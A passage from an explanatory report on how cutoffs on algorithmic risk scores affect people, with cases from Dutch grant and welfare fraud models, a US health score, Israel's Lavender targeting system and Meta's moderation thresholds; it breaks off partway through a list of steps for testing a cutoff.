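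The government still intends to check for misuse of the grant, which has been available again to students in higher education since the 2023–24 academic year. Algorithm Audit did not rule out a new risk profile, but recommended that DUO first draw a larger random sample, justify each criterion and stop using the same criterion at two stages. In June 2026 the education minister sent parliament a behavioral study of misuse of the grant and a review of the ministry's use of indicators related to origin (Letschert, 2026). The ministry's report on its agencies, *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), describes both the refunds and a new control process as still in progress.

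## Cutoffs on learned risk scores

Officials at DUO chose the weights in their points table, but with a learned risk score, software does this instead. The agency supplies records of past cases, each labeled with its outcome, such as "violation" or "no violation". The software finds combinations of features that were more common among the violations and uses them to score each new person. Nobody has to decide how many points living near one's parents is worth, and often nobody can explain why one person scored higher than another.

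Someone still has to choose the cutoff. Many agencies base it on staff capacity, ranking everyone by score and working down the list until staff can take no more cases.

### Cutoffs set by capacity

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claimants and can check 1,000 of them. The cutoff is then whatever score the 1,000th person on the list happens to have. A claimant in 1,100th place escapes a check, but several things could change that:

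| Change | People the office checks | Claimant's place on the list | Does the claimant get a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,100 | No |
| The office hires more staff | 1,200 | 1,100 | Yes |
| The office exempts 150 people higher on the list | 1,000 | 950 | Yes |
| 2,000 low-scoring people join, and the office checks the top tenth | 1,200 | 1,100 | Yes |

The claimant's conduct and score are the same in every row. If the office also retrains its model every year, the score can change too.

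A cutoff of this kind selects the same number of people however much fraud there is. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 checks find a violation. If violations fall by half at every score, the office still checks 1,000 people, and the number of honest people among them rises from 700 to 850. Corbett-Davies and Goel would first decide how high a risk justifies the harm of being selected, and under that approach the office would make fewer checks.

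Capacity also affects the gap between groups. A budget cut raises the cutoff, so fewer people in both groups get a check, and the impact ratio can fall, as in the earlier example of two bell curves.

An agency with 1,000 visits to make has to choose somehow, and ranking people by a good risk score finds more violations per visit than a lottery. But the ranking doesn't show that the last person on the list has given enough cause for a visit. The agency could set a minimum score as well as a maximum number of visits, and use any spare visits for a random sample.

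### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a learned score from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file and code for the version used in 2020 and 2021, along with the training data, which the city had accidentally left in another file.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighborhood, relationships, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, even comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions, with each new tree correcting for errors in the earlier ones. It produced a score between 0 and 1.

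The city referred the top 10 percent for investigation. On average it investigated about 1,000 people a year, or about 3 percent of 30,000, so the cutoff it used in practice was apparently higher than the official one. Some people only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators went into other people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

#### What the model learned from

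The training data described people the city had already investigated. Some had been selected at random, but others were investigated because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. As with DUO's home visits, the rate in the training data partly reflects whom officials chose to check.

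The dataset included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative one would have had about 880. Age was nonetheless by far the most important input, and the model gave younger people higher scores. Its scores for young recipients were therefore mostly extrapolations.

The "fraud" label also covered unintentional violations. Someone who struggles with Dutch may well make more mistakes on forms, so a model could correctly predict mistakes while officials took a high score as a sign of cheating. Help with the forms would then make more sense than a home visit.

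Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that means its checks found violations 50 percent more often, about 32 percent of the people the model picked had broken a rule. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing".

#### Whom it pushed over the line

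Lighthouse Reports ran two kinds of test. In the first, it compared people as they appeared in the data. In the second, it made two copies of the data, gave everyone in each copy the same value for one characteristic, and scored both. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other, with all other inputs the same.

The second test isolates the effect of a characteristic on the model's scores. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor put 2.2 times as many people over the cutoff as setting it to good. About 20 inputs concerned language, and the largest effect came from whether a person had passed the Dutch language requirement. Language is an imperfect proxy for origin, and Turkish speakers were underrepresented among people with high scores.

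The results for parents show why an auditor needs both tests. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. But when Lighthouse Reports changed every record to show a parent of one child and left everything else the same, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other inputs that tend to go with parenthood, such as a past relationship, so deleting the input for children would have left most of it in place.

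Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be over the cutoff, and people with financial problems were more than twice as likely as those without. Financial problems are a common reason for needing welfare, so the model was partly using need as a sign of risk.

When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, more than 26 percent scored above the cutoff, over five times as many as with the profile of a single Dutch man. That cutoff marked the top tenth of the training data, where scores were high because so many of the people in it had broken rules. Taking the top tenth of all welfare recipients instead would lower the cutoff. With an estimate of that lower cutoff, the share of people with the migrant mother profile who scored above it almost doubled, to nearly 50 percent.

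Some of the imaginary people could hardly exist, such as a person over 60 with a small child. More seriously, the city withheld the labels showing who had broken a rule, so Lighthouse Reports could measure selection rates but not error rates, and could not tell whether any group with high scores broke the rules more often.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It had changed the model's inputs four times, then suspended the model in 2021 because its own tests had found bias it could not remove. It also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. The code included a script to check whether some groups were overrepresented in the top tenth, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model but abandoned it after a pilot.

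#### The French family benefits agency

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores recipients of family and housing benefits between 0 and 1, and people near 1 are more likely to be checked. A low income, unemployment, a home in a poor neighborhood, a high rent relative to income, and having a job while disabled all raise the score. As in Rotterdam, several of these features resemble the conditions for receiving help.

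In October 2024, Amnesty International and 14 other organizations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argue that it discriminates against people who are already disadvantaged. Their complaint challenges the whole scoring system, whereas the Dutch student's case concerned a single decision about a grant.

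### A health score that measured cost

A score can also harm a group by accurately predicting the wrong thing. The standard example is a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Here the rule harms the sick patients it does not select.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrollment.

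The program was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the score to predict health care costs. Costs are easy to get from insurance claims, and sicker people's care usually costs more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. In the hospital's data, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic illnesses on average than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more.

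A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction. According to NIHCM, a health care research foundation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

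An audit of selection rates would have missed this problem because the score appeared to favor Black patients. They accounted for about 12 percent of the records but 17.7 percent of the people above the cutoff. Their selection rate was roughly 4.5 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for white patients, an impact ratio of about 1.6. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health.

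The 46.5 percent figure depends on measuring health by the number of chronic conditions. That count is also a proxy, since it gives high blood pressure and heart failure equal weight and does not show who would benefit most from a nurse's attention. But the study also found an error in the same direction using blood tests and other clinical measurements, so the direction is well established even if the exact size of the correction is not.

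### Lavender

The most serious reported use of a learned score is the Israeli military's Lavender system. +972 Magazine, run jointly by Israelis and Palestinians, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, made the system public in April 2024. Their report, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relies mainly on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war.

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate nearly everyone from 1 to 100. The rating estimated how likely the person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system learned from data on known members and searched for people who resembled them.

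Abraham cites examples of suitable features from a 2021 book on such systems, which he attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. In a war, many civilians lose their phones or flee their homes, so such features become much worse proxies just when an army wants to use them.

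#### A cutoff that followed demand

One officer, whom the article calls B., described constant pressure to supply more targets. He said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the military attacked people with lower ratings. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of the population, but the number changed with the cutoff and with how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. Broader definitions included police officers and civil defense workers, who are normally civilians under the law of war.

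*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion piece in the same magazine, also reports pressure from Israel's leadership. It cites an account in the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. About a month later, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. That total includes buildings as well as people, so it does not show how far anyone lowered Lavender's cutoff.

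The benefits office could go only as far down the list as its staffing allowed. Reportedly, the military instead had the capacity to attack more people than were above the cutoff, so it lowered the cutoff.

#### The 10 percent error rate

The officers said the military began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points, but it can't support everything the military reportedly used it for.

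An error rate measured on a sample applies only to the cutoff at which the sample was taken. Suppose a cutoff selects 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. A lower cutoff adds 5,000 people who look less like known militants, and 2,000 of these, or 40 percent, are mistakes. Now 3,000 of the 15,000 people selected are mistakes, and the error rate has doubled from 10 to 20 percent.

The article is also inconsistent about what counted as correct. It describes the sample in one place as a test of whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and elsewhere describes the 10 percent as people who did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many civilians. If the check counted any affiliation as correct, it would have counted a police clerk as correctly identified, even though the clerk would be a false positive under the law of war. Someone who had worked with the team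 that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, which would make such errors more likely.

Other reported mistakes involved relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The article also reports that the system marked some minors, because being over 17 was typical of operatives but not required for being marked.

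#### The check on sex

The officers said that before an attack on a suspected junior militant, the only required identity check was whether the target was a man. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice. The military assumed that the armed groups' military wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

This check finds only mistakes that involve women. B. said most of the errors happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Any of them would pass the check. As with the label "military-aged male", being male counted as confirmation.

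The check also did little for women's safety, although it kept them off the list of targets. The officers said the military usually attacked the targeted men at home at night because they were easier to find there, and one said that most of the people killed in such strikes were women and children.

A second cutoff limited civilian deaths. Two officers said that in the first weeks the military allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant. According to B., the military later lowered the limit to five, then raised it again. He said the lower limit made attacks difficult because a whole family at home could exceed it. If B. is right, the military changed this cutoff, like the first, when it hindered attacks.

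#### The military's reply and later evidence

The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources (AI Incident Database, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It also said analysts must examine every target independently and that it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each strike. Tara John reported that the military did not dispute to CNN that the tool exists. In a later statement carried by the NZ Herald, the military said its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

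The military's claim that it has no system for predicting who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI center. +972 obtained footage of the lecture, so this evidence does not depend on anonymous officers. The speaker described a system that rated people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to Abraham. He also stressed that humans make the final decisions. The lecture does not confirm the 20-second checks, the 10 percent error rate or the lower cutoff on slow days.

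Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its analysis drew partly on media reports, so it is not fully independent confirmation. RUSI, a British defense think tank, points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

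The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026 with testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Twenty-four sources are considerably better than six, but Abraham co-directed the film, which builds on his earlier reporting. Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), an editorial from the *Guardian*, which produced the film, reports that Israeli leaders called it an invented story. The military rejects the film's claim that commanders approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of civilians, Elisha Ben Kimon (2026) reported on the Israeli news site ynet.

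Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. As with Arkin's case for calmer machines, only error rates for both the machine and the soldiers could settle this, and nobody has published them. Another officer argued that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant. This assumes that the military had to attack so many junior militants at home, which by the officers' own account it had not done in earlier wars.

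### Civilians mistaken for threats and civilians missed

The reports about Lavender concern people the system wrongly marked as militants, but systems can also endanger civilians by failing to detect them. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes these two routes to harm. It draws on the literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so it explains how harm could occur but does not measure how often it does.

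The first route is misidentification. In an article on the report, Bruun and Bo, two researchers at SIPRI, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers often use them too. Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be:

| Group | People | Share using prepaid cards | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 90% | 90 |
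| Migrant workers | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 |
| Other residents | 18,000 | 5% | 900 |

The feature finds nine out of ten fighters, but fighters are only about 3.5 percent of the people flagged. Migrant workers are about 62 percent of those flagged, although they make up a tenth of the population. SIPRI notes that a real system would combine phone cards with other features. The card would then add to the score of every migrant worker who used one, and these workers would be among the first civilians to cross the cutoff when commanders lowered it.

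SIPRI's other examples of misidentification include men who carry rifles to hunt or fire them in celebration. A system that learned to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy could classify these men as fighters.

The second route is failure to detect. Before an attack, a military may use software that estimates from phone activity how many civilians are nearby, which undercounts people with little access to phones or the internet. Suppose the software assumes one person per active phone. It would count four people in an apartment where four people each have a phone, but only one in a house where a family of twelve shares a phone. If commanders allow up to five expected civilian deaths, a strike on the house would fall within the limit, and the family would be in danger because it is too poor to own more phones. The +972 article also reports that automated software miscounted the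 civilians in Gaza's homes.

Training data can also go out of date. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict. A system trained on prewar images would have had too few examples of wheelchairs and crutches, and it would miss more people as the war went on.

A higher cutoff is safer for civilians when software looks for threats, because false positives endanger them. When software looks for civilians, the danger comes from false negatives, so a lower cutoff is safer, since it is better to mistake a coat on a chair for a person than to mistake a person for a coat. A single accuracy figure for a system that does both jobs would hide this difference.

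More representative data could reduce both kinds of error, but Bruun and Bo point out that gathering it means more surveillance of the people a military is trying not to harm. The military has to collect more information about the local population to learn which civilians use prepaid cards or share a phone.

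## Confidence thresholds in content moderation

The Israeli military reportedly lowered Lavender's cutoff when it ran short of targets. During the same war, Meta lowered cutoffs in its moderation software because too many hateful comments and gory videos were getting through. Wrongly removing a post does far less harm than wrongly killing someone, but in both cases a lower cutoff leads to more mistakes.

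### From a score to a removal

A moderation classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a particular rule, such as a ban on hate speech. A platform can set several cutoffs for one score. For example, software might remove posts that score at least 90 percent, send those between 60 and 90 percent to a human moderator, and leave up those between 40 and 60 percent but stop recommending them. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) describes a similar system at Meta, in which software acts alone when its confidence is high enough and reviewers handle posts that require knowledge of context or language.

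If the score is calibrated, one in five posts right at a removal cutoff of 80 percent breaks no rule. At a cutoff of 25 percent, it is three in four. Posts well above the line are more often real violations, so the share of mistakes among all removals is lower than that. How much lower depends on how many posts have each score. In this invented example, a platform hides comments that score above the cutoff:

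| Cutoff | Comments hidden | Hidden by mistake | Share of all rule-breaking comments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 33% |
| 40% | 2,500 | 750 (30%) | 64% |
| 25% | 4,000 | 1,770 (44%) | 82% |

Lowering the confidence threshold from 40 to 25 percent hides another 480 comments that break the rules and another 1,020 that don't. Someone who cares mainly about abuse may still accept that.

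The figures change if the classifier misreads a dialect. Suppose it mistakes some ordinary words for abuse, so that comments in the dialect at the 25 percent threshold break a rule only 10 percent of the time. The scores look the same to the people who run the system, so someone who understands the dialect has to check a sample to find the problem. If the checkers misread the dialect in the same way as the software, they will miss it.

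### What Meta changed in October 2023

Meta made at least two separate changes after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and accounts of them often run together.

| | Comments | Graphic posts |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier looks for | Hostile speech | Violent and graphic content |
| Where the change applied | The wider region, then a further cut for the Palestinian territories alone | Israel and Gaza, in all languages |
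| Cutoff | From 80 to 40 percent, then to 25 percent for the Palestinian territories | Lower than before, but no published figure |
| What happens above it | Instagram suppresses the comment | Meta removes the post |
| Who disclosed it | The *Wall Street Journal* | Meta, to its Oversight Board |

Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), in the *Wall Street Journal*, revealed the change for comments. According to the summary in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, comments had surged five- to tenfold. Lowering the cutoff to 40 percent worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A Meta spokesperson said more comments from there broke the rules, and that the company lowered the cutoff further to match the results elsewhere.

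This is a coherent goal. If rule-breaking comments are three times as common in one place as in another and the classifier works equally well in both, a common cutoff leaves about three times as many of them visible there. A lower cutoff narrows that gap but also hides more harmless comments. Meta would have hidden a harmless comment that scored 30 percent if it came from Ramallah, but not if it came from Beirut. Some of Meta's Muslim employees objected that the different cutoffs contradicted the company's public promise to apply its rules equally.

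Meta's explanation may also be incomplete. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell report that Meta's tools worked poorly on Palestinian Arabic. If the classifier scored hateful comments in that dialect too low, more of them would have got through even if they were no more common than elsewhere. Lowering the cutoff catches some of these comments, but Meta then requires the least confidence where its classifier is least reliable.

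Hebrew had the opposite problem. Meta admitted internally that it had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data, according to the *Journal* report quoted in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis*. Not running the classifier avoided false positives but left users without its protection from hostile comments.

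The Intercept also saw hidden comments that consisted only of flags, hearts or hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Instagram had moved these comments to the bottom of the page, where readers had to click to see them. Meta said it hid the Palestinian flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 25 percent cutoff caused Instagram to hide any particular comment.

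The comment cutoff for the Palestinian territories was not strictly a hidden exclusion, because the rule named the place it applied to. The cutoff for graphic posts was closer to one, because it covered both Israel and Gaza and mentioned no group.

### The Al-Shifa video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video apparently filmed after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and its caption condemned the Israeli army. Meta's software removed it under a rule that bans videos of visible internal organs outside medical settings. Software also rejected the user's appeal, again without human review, because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rule.

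The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. After the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not tell whether it showed internal organs. Meta restored the post behind a warning screen and said the post should have stayed up in any case because it raised awareness of the war. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision overturned the original removal and criticized Meta for keeping the restored video out of recommendations.

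The Board thought the lower cutoff might have contributed to the mistake. But if the classifier's confidence was high, the video might have been removed under the old cutoff too. The classifier detects gore, but the exception depends on why someone posts it, so even a score that detected injuries perfectly would be a poor proxy for breaking the rule. An appeal that relies on the same score can't correct this kind of error.

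Meta told the Board that it had lowered the cutoff to prioritize safety during an exceptional surge of graphic material. The lower cutoff reduced the risk of missing violations when there were too few human reviewers, but Meta accepted that it would also remove more harmless posts. To soften the effect, Meta withheld strikes, penalties that can lead to account suspension, when its software removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules. On 11 December the cutoff was still below its pre-attack level.

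The Board agreed that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but said it does not justify erring on the side of removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. Such posts mattered more than usual because few journalists could get into Gaza and its internet kept failing.

Meta also removed content showing Israelis' suffering. The Board's companion case concerned a Facebook video that appeared to show a Hamas fighter kidnapping a woman on 7 October. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* reports that Meta had also lowered its cutoffs for hate speech, incitement and bullying. By November, though, most of the killing was in Gaza, so a neutral cutoff for graphic content probably removed more posts from people there.

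### An earlier warning about Arabic and Hebrew

Meta already had reason to doubt its Arabic classifiers. In September 2022 BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, published a review commissioned by Meta of the company's moderation during the violence of May 2021. Meta then had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic and left up more violating content in Hebrew.

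BSR judged that the Arabic classifiers were likely to be less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers were trained on the decisions of human reviewers. Meta did not reliably send posts in the dialect to reviewers who understood it, so the training data probably included decisions by reviewers who had misread the posts. Reviewers of Hebrew posts were usually fluent and knew the local context.

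Some of the gap came from rules and blocklists rather than scores. Meta's rule on dangerous organizations draws on US terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could hardly discuss their own politics without mentioning a banned organization. A contractor also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results by copying a US Treasury list into a blocklist. The list named the Al Aqsa Brigade, but people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

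BSR found several instances of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no intentional bias. It had no figures on how much content in each language broke the rules, so it could not calculate how much of the difference in removals was unjustified.

Meta (2025) reports that it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, a new system has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no before-and-after figures. Meta also decided not to track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, because it had other priorities. Without data on these attacks, nobody can tell which groups the software fails to protect.

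### Why complaints can't give an error rate

The largest collection of individual cases comes from 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group. Cristiano, a researcher at Utrecht University, led an analysis of 3,520 cases that users submitted to the group between January 2021 and December 2025. About a third involved suspended accounts, and a quarter involved removed posts. Only 1,144 cases had an identifiable rule behind them, and 57 percent of those involved the rule on dangerous organizations. After 7amleh took up the complaints, Meta reversed its decision in 926 cases.

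That is 26 percent of the cases, but it is not Meta's error rate, because people submitted cases only when they believed Meta had wronged them, and nobody knows how many other decisions Meta made. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 400 of the wronged users complain along with 100 others. Then 80 percent of the complaints are justified, although only 10 percent of the removals were mistakes. With the same 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 removals, the platform's error rate would be 1 percent, and the complaints could be identical.

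Even among the submitted cases, reversals are an imperfect measure of mistakes. Meta did not answer nearly half of 7amleh's appeals, so some mistakes probably remain uncorrected. The study also reports that reversals rose from 2 percent before 7 October 2023 to 44 percent afterwards. But the counts behind those percentages, 17 and 330, add up to far fewer than 926, so the jump is hard to interpret.

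Complaints cannot show how one group fares compared with another, because people are more likely to write to an organization they trust to help them. Human Rights Watch asked the public in English, Arabic and Hebrew for cases of censorship of any viewpoint on the war. Of the 1,050 cases it accepted, 1,049 involved support for Palestinians, but it cautioned that this did not necessarily reflect the overall pattern.

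Cristiano acknowledges that the sample is not random, but concludes that Meta is erasing Palestinians from its platforms intentionally. The cases don't establish intent, and BSR, which had access to internal data for 2021, found none. They are much better evidence of how particular mistakes happen. For example, Meta long treated the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise when someone applied it to a person on its list of dangerous individuals. Palestinians also use the word to mourn civilians. Meta ended the blanket ban in July 2024, after the Oversight Board called it too broad, and 7amleh received fewer such complaints afterwards, though it had only 17 in total.

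### Dialects and current moderation models

Software also misreads dialects other than Palestinian Arabic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes the best-known example, from a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues. Classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Some of the bias came from the people who had labeled the training data. Annotators rated fewer tweets offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

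Newer models are better at recognizing meaning, but related problems persist. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services often treated the mere mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and posts that argued against hate. They also missed hate expressed indirectly, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. A customer who raises the cutoff to spare LGBTQIA+ users' own posts will therefore let through more of the abuse aimed at them.

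Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech (such as criticism of a hateful remark) and hateful sentences without slurs or insults. The table shows selected results for an ordinary toxicity classifier and for the larger version of Qwen3Guard, a language model released in 2025 to screen requests to chatbots.

| Language | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed |
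|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 42% | 26% | 9% |
| French | 42% | 54% | 30% | 12% |
| Portuguese | 58% | 25% | 26% | 12% |
| Arabic | 44% | 52% | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 58% | 19% | 20% | 77% |

The classifier used a cutoff of 0.5 in every language, but its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. As a result, French speakers got less protection, and Portuguese speakers had more harmless sentences flagged.

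Separate cutoffs for each language would not have helped much, because the classifier could barely tell hateful sentences from harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues measured the chance that a random hateful sentence scores higher than a random harmless one, where 50 percent is guessing. The classifier's result was 52 to 64 percent. The larger Qwen3Guard averaged 81 percent in nine of the languages, but only 59 percent in Arabic and 54 percent in Hindi written in Latin letters. Individual native speakers reached the equivalent of 86 and 92 percent in those two languages. PolyGuard, a moderation model whose training covered both, did no better than Qwen3Guard in either.

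An audit of false positives alone would have given a misleading ranking of these languages. Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, apparently because it detected so little of the hate.

The test sentences were deliberately hard, so the percentages don't show how often these systems make mistakes on real posts. The chatbot screeners were also working outside their intended task, and two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety software. The test had no separate sample of African American English, so it can't show whether the gap from 2019 has closed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that software still disproportionately flags text resembling the dialect, even if the text doesn't mention race. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in reward models, which score chatbots' answers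 during training. On average, these models were 4 percent less accurate at matching human preferences for African American Language than for mainstream white English.

### Higher cutoffs since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require more confidence before removing posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta was removing millions of posts a day at the time, so this would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals daily. The company raised its cutoffs, switched off some error-prone systems and in some cases added more layers of review. For less severe violations, it now relies more on people reporting posts.

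Meta says it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States within a few months, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, at above 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram by mid-2026.

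People whose harmless posts now stay up have clearly benefited. But fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean better software, since a platform that removes half as many posts at the same precision also makes half as many wrongful removals. eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and removals for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. In the invented example above, raising the cutoff from 40 to 80 percent increases precision from 70 to 90 percent, but the share of rule-breaking comments the platform hides falls from 64 to 33 percent.

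The harm to people who encounter abuse is harder to measure. Meta reports that most kinds of violating content did not become more common at first, but on Facebook in early 2025, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributed both increases to more sharing of such posts, and the increase in graphic content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21 percent by the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to world events. In 2025 Meta also changed how its reviewers label samples, so the figures are not fully comparable.

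The comparison is even weaker for hate speech, because Meta loosened the rules themselves in January 2025. An insult that only the old rules banned no longer counts as a violation, so leaving it up doesn't raise the rate of hate speech in Meta's figures. EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that Meta applied its new tolerance selectively, particularly by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. LGBTQ+ users may have gained from fewer wrongful removals and lost from more abuse, but the published totals can't show which effect was larger.

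The precision figures are averages for each platform, so they can hide a poor result for a small language. If a language accounted for 2 percent of removals and half of those were wrong, overall precision could still be 90 percent. News Sniffer's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, an archived news report, describes an internal system that tracks precision in many languages, so Meta could probably publish more detail.

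Palestinian users may have gained less than most from Meta's higher cutoffs. Meta continued to focus on what it considers the most severe violations, including terrorism, and most of the 7amleh cases with an identifiable rule fell under its policy on dangerous organizations.

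## How to test a proposed cutoff before it is used

DUO knew every student's type of education, age and registered address before it sent out any inspectors. It could have scored all the students then and asked the national statistics office how many in each risk category had a family background outside Europe. That would have revealed the gap in the scores about a decade before journalists reported on the home visits, at very little cost compared with the 61 million euros set aside for refunds.

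### Eight steps

1. Write down the property that the proxy feature stands for, and what will happen to the people the rule selects.
2. List the people who could fall on the wrong side of the cutoff, with the reason for each.
3. Run the rule on past cases, or on simulated ones if there are none.
4. Count selections and errors in each group at the cutoff the agency actually plans to use.
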